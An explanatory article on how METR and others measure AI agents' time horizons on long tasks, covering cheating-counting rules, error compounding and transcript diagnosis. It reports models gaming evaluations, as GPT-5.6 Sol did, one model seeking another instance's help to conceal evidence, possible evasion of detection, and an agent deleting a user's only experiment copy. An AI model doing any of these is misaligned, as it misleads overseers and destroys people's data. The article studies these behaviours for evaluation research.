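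How cheating is counted also changes how Sol compares with its rivals. Under the standard rule, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Counting the cheating as success would have put Sol far ahead of both.

METR concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores. Because OpenAI supplied those scores, the conclusion is less independent than a measurement would have been. OpenAI also had to approve the published text, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

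### Failures, successes or missing data?

Suppose an agent attempts one long task six times. It succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly once and cheats three times. On another task, it cheats every time:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Success rate, task A | Success rate, task B |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 2/6 = 33% | 0% |
| Leave out | 2/3 = 67% | No data |
| Count as successes | 5/6 = 83% | 100% |

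Counting cheating as failure matches how a user would judge the result, since someone who asks for a faster program and gets one that fools the speed test hasn't got what they asked for. It also means that cheating can't raise the published score. But the rule mixes up ability with behaviour. The agent might have solved task B honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there, so a zero could seriously understate what the model can do. This matters a great deal when the test is meant to rule out a dangerous ability.

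Leaving out the cheating runs assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the honest ones. This probably overstates the agent's success rate, since an agent has more reason to look for a shortcut when it is stuck. Leaving them out also discards whole tasks like B. In Sol's case, METR lost all its data on several informative long tasks, which is why the interval became so wide.

Counting cheating as success generally defeats the purpose of a time horizon. An agent may take the same few minutes to extract an answer whether the honest work would take a person one hour or a hundred, so its success is no evidence that it can do a hundred hours of work. The case for counting cheating is that finding a flaw in a test takes skill, and that some task instructions are vague enough to make the agent's method arguably legitimate. If reviewers decide that a method was allowed, they should count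 it.

Together, the two extreme rules give a range for honest performance. Each cheating run would have either succeeded or failed had it been honest, so the honest success rate on task A would have been between 33% and 83%. Likewise, Sol's horizon is roughly between 11.3 and 270 hours, before allowing for random error and missed cheating. METR's standard rule is the best choice for a headline figure, provided that the other two results and the share of cheating runs appear next to it. When the results are as far apart as Sol's, the headline should be that the test failed to measure the model.

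A better remedy is to remove the shortcut and run the task again. METR had already revised or dropped tasks that were easy to exploit when it updated its task set in January. It also believes that prompts and exact task wording affect how often a model cheats, so clearer rules may help. A longer or stricter check can serve the same purpose, as with the full chests in Factorio. These measures don't protect against weak tests. Chen and colleagues cite research in which a substantial share of reported SWE-bench successes came from inadequate tests or leaked answers, and an agent can benefit from either without trying to cheat.

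METR has since relied on other kinds of evidence as well. In its November evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, based mainly on one task about training a small language model quickly and on information from Anthropic. That month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities they track for METR are getting harder to measure.

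Detected cheating may now be falling. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If so, the choice of counting rule will matter less. But METR warned in June that a sharp drop in visible misbehaviour could also mean that models had learned to evade detection, and one incident OpenAI had disclosed to it involved attempts to get another instance of the model to conceal evidence. Testers can measure how much cheating reviewers catch by secretly adding known examples to the runs. If reviewers catch 16 of 20, a true cheating rate of 10% will appear as about 8%, and the other two percentage points will be counted as successes.

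## Finding out why long runs fail

A success rate shows how often an agent fails but not why, and the remedy depends on the cause. Giving an agent more time won't help if it has misunderstood the request, nor will a better planner if it has forgotten a fact it needs. Some decline in success rate is expected on longer tasks, though, because even rare errors add up over hundreds of steps.

### Small errors over many steps

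Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and one error ruins the run. Its chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. The length H at which its success rate drops to s satisfies pᴴ = s, so

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 7 |
| 99% | 22 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 223 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 2,231 | 6,931 |

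*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests can hide progress. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step gains less than one percentage point on a single-step test, but it can complete tasks ten times as long.

Real agents break every assumption behind the formula. For instance, they sometimes recover from errors. If an agent finds and repairs nine errors in ten, 99% accuracy per step is equivalent to 99.9%, and the run length at which it has a 50% chance of success grows from 69 steps to 693.

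Errors also come in clusters. In Vending-Bench, for example, runs tended to go either well or disastrously. Suppose runs are 100 steps long and 1% of all steps are wrong. If the errors are independent, 37% of runs contain none, but if they all fall in one run out of ten, 90% contain none. Chen and colleagues therefore treat independent errors as a baseline to test against.

Steps also differ in how likely they are to succeed. If a task has 99 routine steps that each succeed 99.99% of the time and one hard step that succeeds 50% of the time, the agent completes the task 49.5% of the time. Another 100 routine steps would lower this only to 49%, but a formula that assumes the same success rate for every step, fitted to the shorter task, predicts 24.5%.

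### Ord's constant failure rate

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's results, replacing steps with the time a person would need. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, its success rate on a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/T),

where T is its 50% time horizon. The rate is 50% at one horizon length, 25% at two and 12.5% at three. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.322 times the 50% horizon. Ord thought the rough fit to METR's data suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

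GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, which predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. METR's figure was 25, with a 95% interval of 8 to 65, according to a forum thread started by tdko, in *tdko's shortform*. The prediction is inside the interval, so GPT-5 alone doesn't refute the model. But other agents miss in the same direction:

| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio (0.32 predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|
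| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 80 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |

All four attempted much the same tasks, so this is weaker evidence than four independent misses would be. Still, Ord has since changed his mind. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis that fits METR's data with a Weibull curve,

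S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ).

With k = 1 the failure rate is constant, and with k below 1 it falls as tasks get longer. The AI models cluster around k = 0.6. At that value, the 80% horizon is 0.322^(1/0.6) = 0.15 times the 50% horizon, or 21 minutes for GPT-5, which is much closer to the measured 25 minutes than the estimate with k = 1.

This could mean that an agent that gets through the early part of a task has understood it and is less likely to fail later. But METR's data cover tasks of different lengths and don't show when in a run the agent failed. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve, as Ord pointed out in a footnote to his original essay. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of 20 minutes and half have one of ten hours, each with a constant failure rate. The combined 80% horizon is then 14 minutes and the 50% horizon is 73 minutes, a ratio of 0.19.

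The mixture is at least part of the explanation, because GPT-5 either always or never completed most of the tasks near its horizon. An agent that fails the same task every time probably lacks something the task requires, rather than failing by chance. The measured horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes when METR enlarged its task set in January 2026.

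People's success rates decline more slowly. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour ones. If their failure rate were constant, they would succeed only 0.4% of the time (2⁻⁸) on the 12-hour tasks, which span eight 90-minute periods. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, but it halves the success rate each time the task length doubles instead of every 90 minutes.) People may be better at correcting mistakes, but the human curve also combines people of different ability, which would flatten it.

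### Supplying the plan and testing execution

Fitting curves can't separate planning from execution, so Sinha and colleagues built a task that needs no planning. The model gets all the knowledge it needs in a dictionary that assigns numbers to five-letter words. The plan is also supplied, as a sequence of these words. At every turn the model receives the next word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" is 12, "chair" is −30 and "river" is 7, the correct totals are 12, −18 and −11.

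Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller models tested without reasoning, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns, so its accuracy was falling as the runs went on.

Accuracy might have dropped because the history got longer, or because the model was reacting to its own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history with a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old error didn't automatically spoil later answers. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further with more errors in the history, an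 effect they call self-conditioning. Models with over 200 billion parameters had almost no trouble with an error-free history of 100 turns, but wrong answers still made them less accurate.

With reasoning, earlier errors no longer lowered the accuracy of Qwen3 models, which stayed stable at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce a correct answer and not just a likely continuation, or discarding the reasoning from earlier turns may have helped them handle each turn independently. Removing old history also helped models without reasoning, but asking them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

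The researchers then gave reasoning models many words at once and looked for the longest list each could add up with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, GPT-5 made an error about once in 10,000 steps. A coding agent would do the sum with a two-line program, so the test measures a skill that agents can often replace with code. They still have to do vaguer steps themselves, such as judging search results.

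Work from 2026 suggests that reasoning only partly solves the problem. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave 11 reasoning models failed attempts at problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles. Their new answers tended to resemble the failed ones, and labelling an attempt as wrong generally didn't prevent this. Frontier models lost less accuracy than small open ones. The results may differ from those on the running-total task because an old attempt at the same problem is an obvious starting point, while old totals are irrelevant once the model has the latest one. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that earlier mistakes could mislead models even on questions they would otherwise answer confidently.

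Some execution errors happen because the model loses information. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a study of the same Qwen3 models, contrasts its results with a test by Pai and Xian in which a model had to carry a state through 196 dependent tool calls. That model lost track of which round it was in, while the Qwen3 models, which wrote their counter down, did not. The tasks differed, but keeping a written counter is a simple precaution.

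None of these studies repeats the running-total test on models such as GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.2, so the size of the effect in current frontier models is unknown.

### How errors spread in real runs

Real tasks don't come with a correct plan, so people have to judge where a run went wrong. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, did this for 2,518 runs of software, terminal and bioinformatics tasks. They counted a step as a mistake only if it was a decision the agent committed to, was wrong given the evidence available at the time, and led away from any path to a solution.

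After its first mistake, the agent still solved the task in 30.5% of runs and never noticed the mistake in 38.5%. A run counts as not recovered if the agent repaired its first mistake but failed because of another, so the 30.5% understates how often agents repair individual mistakes.

In these runs, a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong when the previous step was wrong. The errors were far from independent, but this doesn't prove self-conditioning, because a difficult stretch of work can also produce several errors in a row. Invalid actions were the most common mistakes, but most of them resulted from an earlier error. Mistakes in reasoning and planning were more often the original error, so someone who counts error messages would tend to misidentify the cause of a failure.

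Feedback from the environment made a large difference to whether agents recovered from mistakes. Software agents often failed to notice their mistakes but recovered because the environment exposed them. Agents working in a terminal noticed problems more often but got less useful feedback and stayed stuck.

Recovering from only some errors may not be enough to complete a task. In 727 runs that contained errors, *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 20.6% when they recovered from none and 18.0% when they recovered from only some. The last group isn't quite comparable with the others, because it includes only runs with at least two errors. Recovering from one error did seem to help agents with later errors of the same type. They recovered from 76.0% of these, but only 47.5% of later errors of a different type.

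Failures in long runs usually start early. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) places the median origin of failure 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of failed runs, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

### Diagnosing a transcript

These findings suggest starting from the failure and working backwards:

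1. Identify the requirement that the final result doesn't meet, or the harm the agent did.
2. Find the earliest step that led to it. Judge that step by what the agent knew then, not by what happened later.
3. Check whether the agent repaired the error. If both its record and the environment were right again, move on to the next error.
4. Classify the first error that it didn't repair.
5. Rerun from just before that step with one thing changed, to test the diagnosis.

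| Type of error | Example | What to change in the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | The owner wants growth, and the agent cuts costs | Restate the request |
| Wrong belief about the state | The agent reorders goods that are already on their way | Supply the correct fact |
| Lost information | A summary drops the ban on deleting bank records | Put the ban back |
| Bad action | The agent means to order 10 units and orders 100 | Replace the action with the intended one |
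| Failed check | The agent misreads a failing test as a pass | State the test's result plainly |
| Early stop | The agent submits the accounts without the year-end figures | Tell it what remains to be done |

An early error often persists because a later check misses it. It's best to record both the error and the check that missed it, to explain how the problem began and why it lasted.

Rahman and colleagues published a run that shows why step 1 includes harm. An agent building a software project ran out of disk space, cleared the largest directory it could find and finished the build. The test scored the run as solved, but the directory had held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and weeks of computation were lost.

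The build met its requirement, so the diagnosis starts with the lost experiment. The earliest step that led to the loss was the deletion, since running out of space did no harm by itself, and the agent couldn't undo it because there was no other copy. The agent had picked the directory by size, which is no evidence that the contents are disposable, so the error is best classified as a wrong belief about the state. To test this, a reviewer could restore the disk, tell the agent that the directory holds the only copy of an experiment, and let it continue. If the agent then frees space some other way, the result supports the diagnosis. If it deletes the directory anyway, the problem is that its goal puts the build above the user's data.

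The deletion might not count as a mistake under the researchers' definition, because it didn't lead away from a solution to the assigned task. They needed a separate safety audit to catch such cases.

Reviewers sometimes disagree. Rahman and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Two people identifying the first mistake reached 0.73. Two language models classifying mistakes reached 0.66 for ten broad families but only 0.30 for the most detailed categories, which is a good reason to use a short list of categories.

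Models are also poor at finding the step where a run went wrong. The best of six frontier models used as judges located the first mistake in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of terminal runs. Scout, a small model trained on the human labels, did better than all six. But *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that such labels are costly and often ambiguous, and that finding the decisive step may take expert knowledge. For now, a person should check a model's diagnosis before anyone acts on it.

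### Changing the record and the world separately

An agent's error can persist in its history or in the environment. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) changed one while holding the other fixed. They paused agents partway through a task, restored that exact state for each test, edited it and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue.

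In their first experiment, an agent had to fill in a grid, such as a weekly plan, and had already entered a wrong value. The researchers left the wrong value in place at 319 such points and changed only the history. They measured the share of the next few unfinished squares that ended up correct:

| History given to the model | Correct squares |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50% |
| With an uninformative note | 51% |
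| With a note that identifies the error and gives the correct value | 66% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had entered the correct value | 44% |

The last two histories both contain the correct value, so seeing it isn't enough. The rewritten history also implies that the square is finished, so the model has less reason to go back to it. The comparison is imperfect because the note came from the user and may have carried more authority. Most runs used all 24 steps, so a higher step limit might narrow the gap.

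This is consistent with Sinha and colleagues, whose models did better with a clean history. In the running-total task, the total exists only in the history, so correcting the history corrects everything, whereas in the grid the same correction leaves the wrong value where it was.

The second experiment changed the environment as well. It used AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday applications, and stopped the agent just after it had changed a database. The researchers either kept the change or undid it, and told the model that the change had either succeeded or failed. The figures are success rates on the whole task:

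| Database | Message reports failure | Message reports success |
|---|---|---|
| Change undone | 45% | 28% |
| Change kept | 38% | 49% |

In both rows, the true message gave the better result, and the pattern was statistically significant at the 95% level in seven of the eight models tested. A harness that summarises or repairs an agent's history should therefore check its summary against the environment. Mismatches between the history and the environment also arise without tampering. Of the 1,074 grid runs that the agent declared finished, 393 still contained a wrong value that an earlier message had confirmed as set.

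Restoring the environment to a point before the error is a more thorough repair, but it can erase what the agent learned from failing. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) proposes a harness that restores a saved state and keeps only the lessons that still apply. The harness has to decide when to step in, how far back to go and what to keep. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* estimates that restoring the agent's own state alone would have been enough in only 35 of 95 runs.

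### Weighing the explanations

Chen and colleagues find no tested general theory of why long runs fail. They think noticing and recovering from failure matters more than the quality of individual steps. The largest group of papers in their survey, 584 of 1,547, concerns execution and recovery, but they acknowledge that this may only reflect which research takes the fewest resources.

The evidence is strongest for poor checking. Agents in the studies above often missed errors that their own transcripts contradicted, and did better when the environment exposed those errors. Choosing between attempts also helps. When Rahman and colleagues used Scout to pick the best of several runs, success on Terminal-Bench rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. But self-checking may not fix the problem. In an older comparison cited by Chen and colleagues, GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors without outside help,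 while a much more accurate model corrected only 16.7%, perhaps because its errors were harder to fix.

Rahman and colleagues trace most fatal errors to reasoning and planning, which is good evidence that failures begin in planning. But a language model classified the errors, and the category is broad enough to include a false belief about a file. Planning more often doesn't necessarily help. Chen and colleagues cite a study of data tasks in which agents that planned everything in advance, and replanned only when necessary, used a half to a third as many tokens as agents that reasoned before every action, and were just as accurate.

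Memory failures seem to come less from limited capacity than from difficulty tracking which facts are current. Large models handled 100 turns of correct history in the running-total test, but seven memory systems averaged 27.9% accuracy on another test cited in the survey, in which later information competed with or replaced earlier facts.

Slips in routine execution are probably a minor cause of failure for current models, since GPT-5 could already carry out long series of steps in 2025 and agents can use code for much of this work. Slips matter more for small models and for models that answer without reasoning.

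Training may explain why a model has a weakness, rather than what went wrong in a particular run, so a transcript can't show whether training is the cause. The best evidence here is that Qwen3's reasoning versions resisted their own earlier errors, while the versions without reasoning didn't. But the two groups also handled past reasoning differently, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

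## Expressing results as the length of human work

One agent resolves 28% of the tasks on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, and another ends a year of running a vending machine with $9,600. These scores don't show which agent is better at long tasks because they have no common unit. METR solves this by expressing ability in human working time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

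### From timed people to a fitted curve

METR calculates a horizon like this:

1. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on its tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as quickly as they can.
2. For each task, it takes the geometric mean of the successful times. This is the task's length, t.
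3. The agent attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
4. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length.
5. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the horizon, h.
6. METR redraws the task families, tasks and attempts at random and fits the curve again, many times over, to get a 95% interval.

METR finds most of these people through its staff's professional networks, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). They must pass a qualification task and have either a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities or more than three years of relevant experience. About four people attempt a typical task, according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026).

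The geometric mean of n times is the nth root of their product. If three people take 30 minutes, one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 30 × 60 × 240, or about 76 minutes, while the ordinary average is 110 minutes. The geometric mean suits completion times because people differ by multiples. Someone who takes twice as long as usual is about as common as someone who takes half as long, and the geometric mean gives the two equal influence.

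The curve in step 4 is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))).

When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates h and β for each agent by finding the values that make the observed passes and failures most likely.

Some tasks are similar to each other, so METR weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 similar tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated ones.

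### GPT-5 at 50%, 80% and 99%

GPT-5's original horizons, 137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, are enough to recover its whole curve. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so

β × (log₂ 137 − log₂ 25) = ln 4,

which gives β = 1.386 / 2.454 ≈ 0.56. Each doubling of a task's length then multiplies GPT-5's odds of success by e^(−0.56), or about 0.57.

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
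| 29 seconds | 99% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 16 hours | 17% |

For the first row, the odds are 99 to 1, and ln 99 / 0.56 is just over eight doublings. Halving 137 minutes that many times leaves about half a minute.

METR does not report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, including very short ones that are hard to design and to time people on. The result would also be much more sensitive to broken tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 99% fails about once in 100 attempts, so a single broken task can double its apparent failure rate.

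The half-minute figure also depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. If GPT-5 had a 0.5% chance of failing any task, however easy, and h and β stayed the same, its 99% horizon would drop from 29 seconds to about 12. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend to the ones it publishes, but it has not measured this. Someone who needs an agent to be right 99 times in 100 should test it on the job in question.

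### From seven months to under four

METR published its first time horizons in March 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest, at a little under an hour. The longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

In January 2026 it moved to Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which took the total from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Most estimates changed, some of them a lot. The brackets hold 95% intervals:

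| Model | Original tasks, minutes | Time Horizon 1.1, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The older model's estimate fell and the newer models' estimates rose, so the trend got steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for selecting them. The upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, but the interval still runs from under three hours to twelve hours.

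The doubling time depends on the set of tasks and even more on where the trend line starts:

| Models included | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | Original | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | 10 times |
| Since 2024 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | 17 times |

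A doubling time quoted without a start date is close to meaningless. The original figure for the plot was seven months, but press accounts often give it as four, which is roughly the later estimate for models since 2023.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the fitting. The procedure had included a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve a little too shallow. A strong agent passes most of the short tasks, and a shallow curve that starts from those passes takes longer to come down to 50%. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, as METR explained in a research note that month. (The figures in the table of models above predate the correction.)

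Claude Opus 4.6 was estimated at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the plot and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A month later, METR also could not produce a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated.

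### The November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues published an update to METR's time horizon plot on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that are more open-ended. Models still did worse than people on tasks that needed judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

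Those two figures fit the earlier ones reasonably well. Opus 4.6 was at 12 hours in February. If that doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach 12 × 2^(7/3.6), or about 46 hours, by September, when GPT-6 Astra was already in use. This check is rough because the two estimates come from different sets of tasks. The working-week figure is also second-hand, and METR's intervals at the top of its range have been very wide, so the true value could plausibly be 20 or 80 hours instead of 40.

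Progress was also faster than forecast. In January, Cotra's median guess for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. By March, Cotra had raised that guess to over 100 hours, if the horizon could still be measured.

Cotra also doubts that the idea works for tasks that take weeks. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, but they may benefit from splitting a month-long software project, with one building the checkout page while another builds the stock list. If most long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, an agent that can reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to keep going on a project of any size, given good records and other agents to delegate to. Its horizon would then stop being informative.

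Cotra expects this to work only partly, because people on a large project benefit from understanding the whole project. Dividing a six-month project well enough that workers could do without that understanding might take two months. A colleague of Cotra's has proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need to finish it, since a team can split up whatever work is divisible.

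### Few long tasks, and guesses at their length

In a March 2026 research note, METR calls the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty. Time Horizon 1.1 has only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to 30 hours, and the confidence intervals on its estimates often reach a factor of two in each direction. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably, so adding or removing a few tasks could noticeably shift its result.

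About 15% of the tasks are public. When METR excluded them, most models' 50% horizons hardly changed, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench, five machine-learning research tasks on which the model had done extremely well. The drop is more likely to have occurred because five tasks are enough to change a horizon by hours than because the model was trained on the answers. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them, METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation, and the model is also good at similar tasks elsewhere.

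The human times are also uncertain. METR has no valid human timing for 29% of the tasks, usually because nobody succeeded or nobody tried, so it uses an expert's estimate instead. These estimates are most common among the longest tasks, where the uncertainty matters most.

The note estimates the size of these errors from tasks with several timings, or with both a timing and a guess. About 80% of guesses fall within a factor of four of the true length, so a task guessed at eight hours might take anywhere from two to 32. For single timings, the 80% range is a factor of three, which narrows to about 1.65 if four people complete the task and their errors are independent.

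Random errors of this kind don't simply cancel out. Some tasks rank among the longest because somebody guessed too high, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than estimated, and an agent that solves them gets too much credit. METR's note tries two corrections. One caps every task at eight hours, which lowers recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%. The other adds extra noise to the task lengths, measures how far the horizon moves, and extrapolates back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, this gives a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% lower than the standard estimate. The extrapolation is uncertain, because the extra noise made no difference to the horizon in some simulations and more than doubled it in others.

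### The people who failed

METR estimates a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful human attempts, and acknowledges that this rule biases task lengths downwards. For example, if two people finish a task in two and three hours and two others each give up after eight hours, the rule gives a length of 2.4 hours. If the two who gave up would have needed at least eight hours to finish, the geometric mean over all four would be at least 4.4 hours.

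In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) added the failed attempts back into the data, which raised time horizons by 28% to 47%. For Opus 4.6, this increase is about as large as the reduction from correcting for noise. Multiplying the two corrections together gives a horizon of 10 to 11 hours, close to the standard 12, but the corrections overlap, so the combined figure is only a rough estimate.

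People succeeded on only about a fifth of METR's 12-hour tasks, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon, meaning a 50% success rate on tasks of that length, succeeds more than twice as often as they did. Some of them may have stopped because the pay wasn't worth it, which would make the comparison unfair to them. Still, a 50% success rate on long tasks doesn't mean an agent is half as good as a person.

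METR thinks its task lengths are probably too long for comparing an agent with an expert employee who already knows the project, because the people it times start with no background. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelance contractor two hours.

### The shape of the curve

The logistic curve gives agents a very high chance of passing short tasks, but they occasionally fail them. If the curve gives an agent a 99.9% chance of passing and the agent fails, the fitting penalty is −ln(0.001) = 6.9, about ten times the 0.69 penalty for failing a task rated at 50%. One such failure therefore flattens the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon. For a model near the top of METR's range, flattening also raises the 50% horizon, because there are too few long tasks to keep the curve low at its right-hand end.

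METR recalculated Opus 4.6's time horizons after changing all its results on tasks under 15 minutes to passes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the model's record had improved, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

The note compares several other curves, including one that gives every model the same slope. That version predicted results on unseen families of tasks better than the standard method did. Nguyen and Fithian found the same in their own tests, where it won on 11 of 12 measures. These are some of the resulting estimates for Opus 4.6:

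| Method | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard | 12 hours |
| Same slope for all models | About 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Adjusted for noisy task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

METR replies that reasonable alternatives stay inside the published interval. All of these do, though the last only barely, but most of them lower the estimate. A single estimate for Opus 4.6 should therefore probably be below 12 hours, unless the reader thinks the failed human attempts justify raising it.

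### Minutes are not units of difficulty

Every objection so far accepts that a longer task is a harder one, and that each doubling adds about the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 with the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that works out how hard each question is from who gets it right, and how able each person is from which questions they get right. In one of their models, the chance p that agent j solves task i follows

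ln(p / (1 − p)) = αⱼ − βθᵢ,

where αⱼ is the agent's ability and θᵢ the task's difficulty. Difficulty in turn depends on human time through a function f(log₂ t), plus an allowance for the task and its family. METR's method amounts to assuming that f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let it bend.

The curve relating human completion time to difficulty for AI models is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. For an AI model, a 25-minute task in this collection is barely harder than a 3-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. People may spend the extra minutes mostly on typing and looking things up, which require little effort from an agent, but the cause is unclear from the data.

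GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 60 minutes, a difference of about four doublings. Three of those were below 30 minutes, where doubling the horizon required little improvement. The plot therefore probably exaggerates progress between 2023 and early 2025. This doesn't apply to later models, whose horizons are all above the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons themselves grew exponentially.

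Horizons inside the flat stretch are also hard to estimate precisely. If difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, a small change in an agent's success rate can move its horizon by many minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian also checked whether repeated runs are independent, as the standard fit assumes. According to a summary of their work in Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), an agent's runs at the same task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, while independence would predict about 60%. Six runs of one task therefore provide much less information than single runs of six different tasks. METR allows for this when calculating its intervals, by resampling whole tasks, but not when fitting its curve.

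### Why the doubling time holds up better

In late November 2026, ErnestScribbler published a check of how uncertainty in the human times affects the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less certain. If the human times were all too long or all too short, by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3.

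There is a simple reason for the difference. Suppose every task really takes c times as long as METR thinks. Every horizon is then c times longer too, and

log₂(c × h₂) − log₂(c × h₁) = log₂ h₂ − log₂ h₁,

so the number of doublings between two models stays the same.

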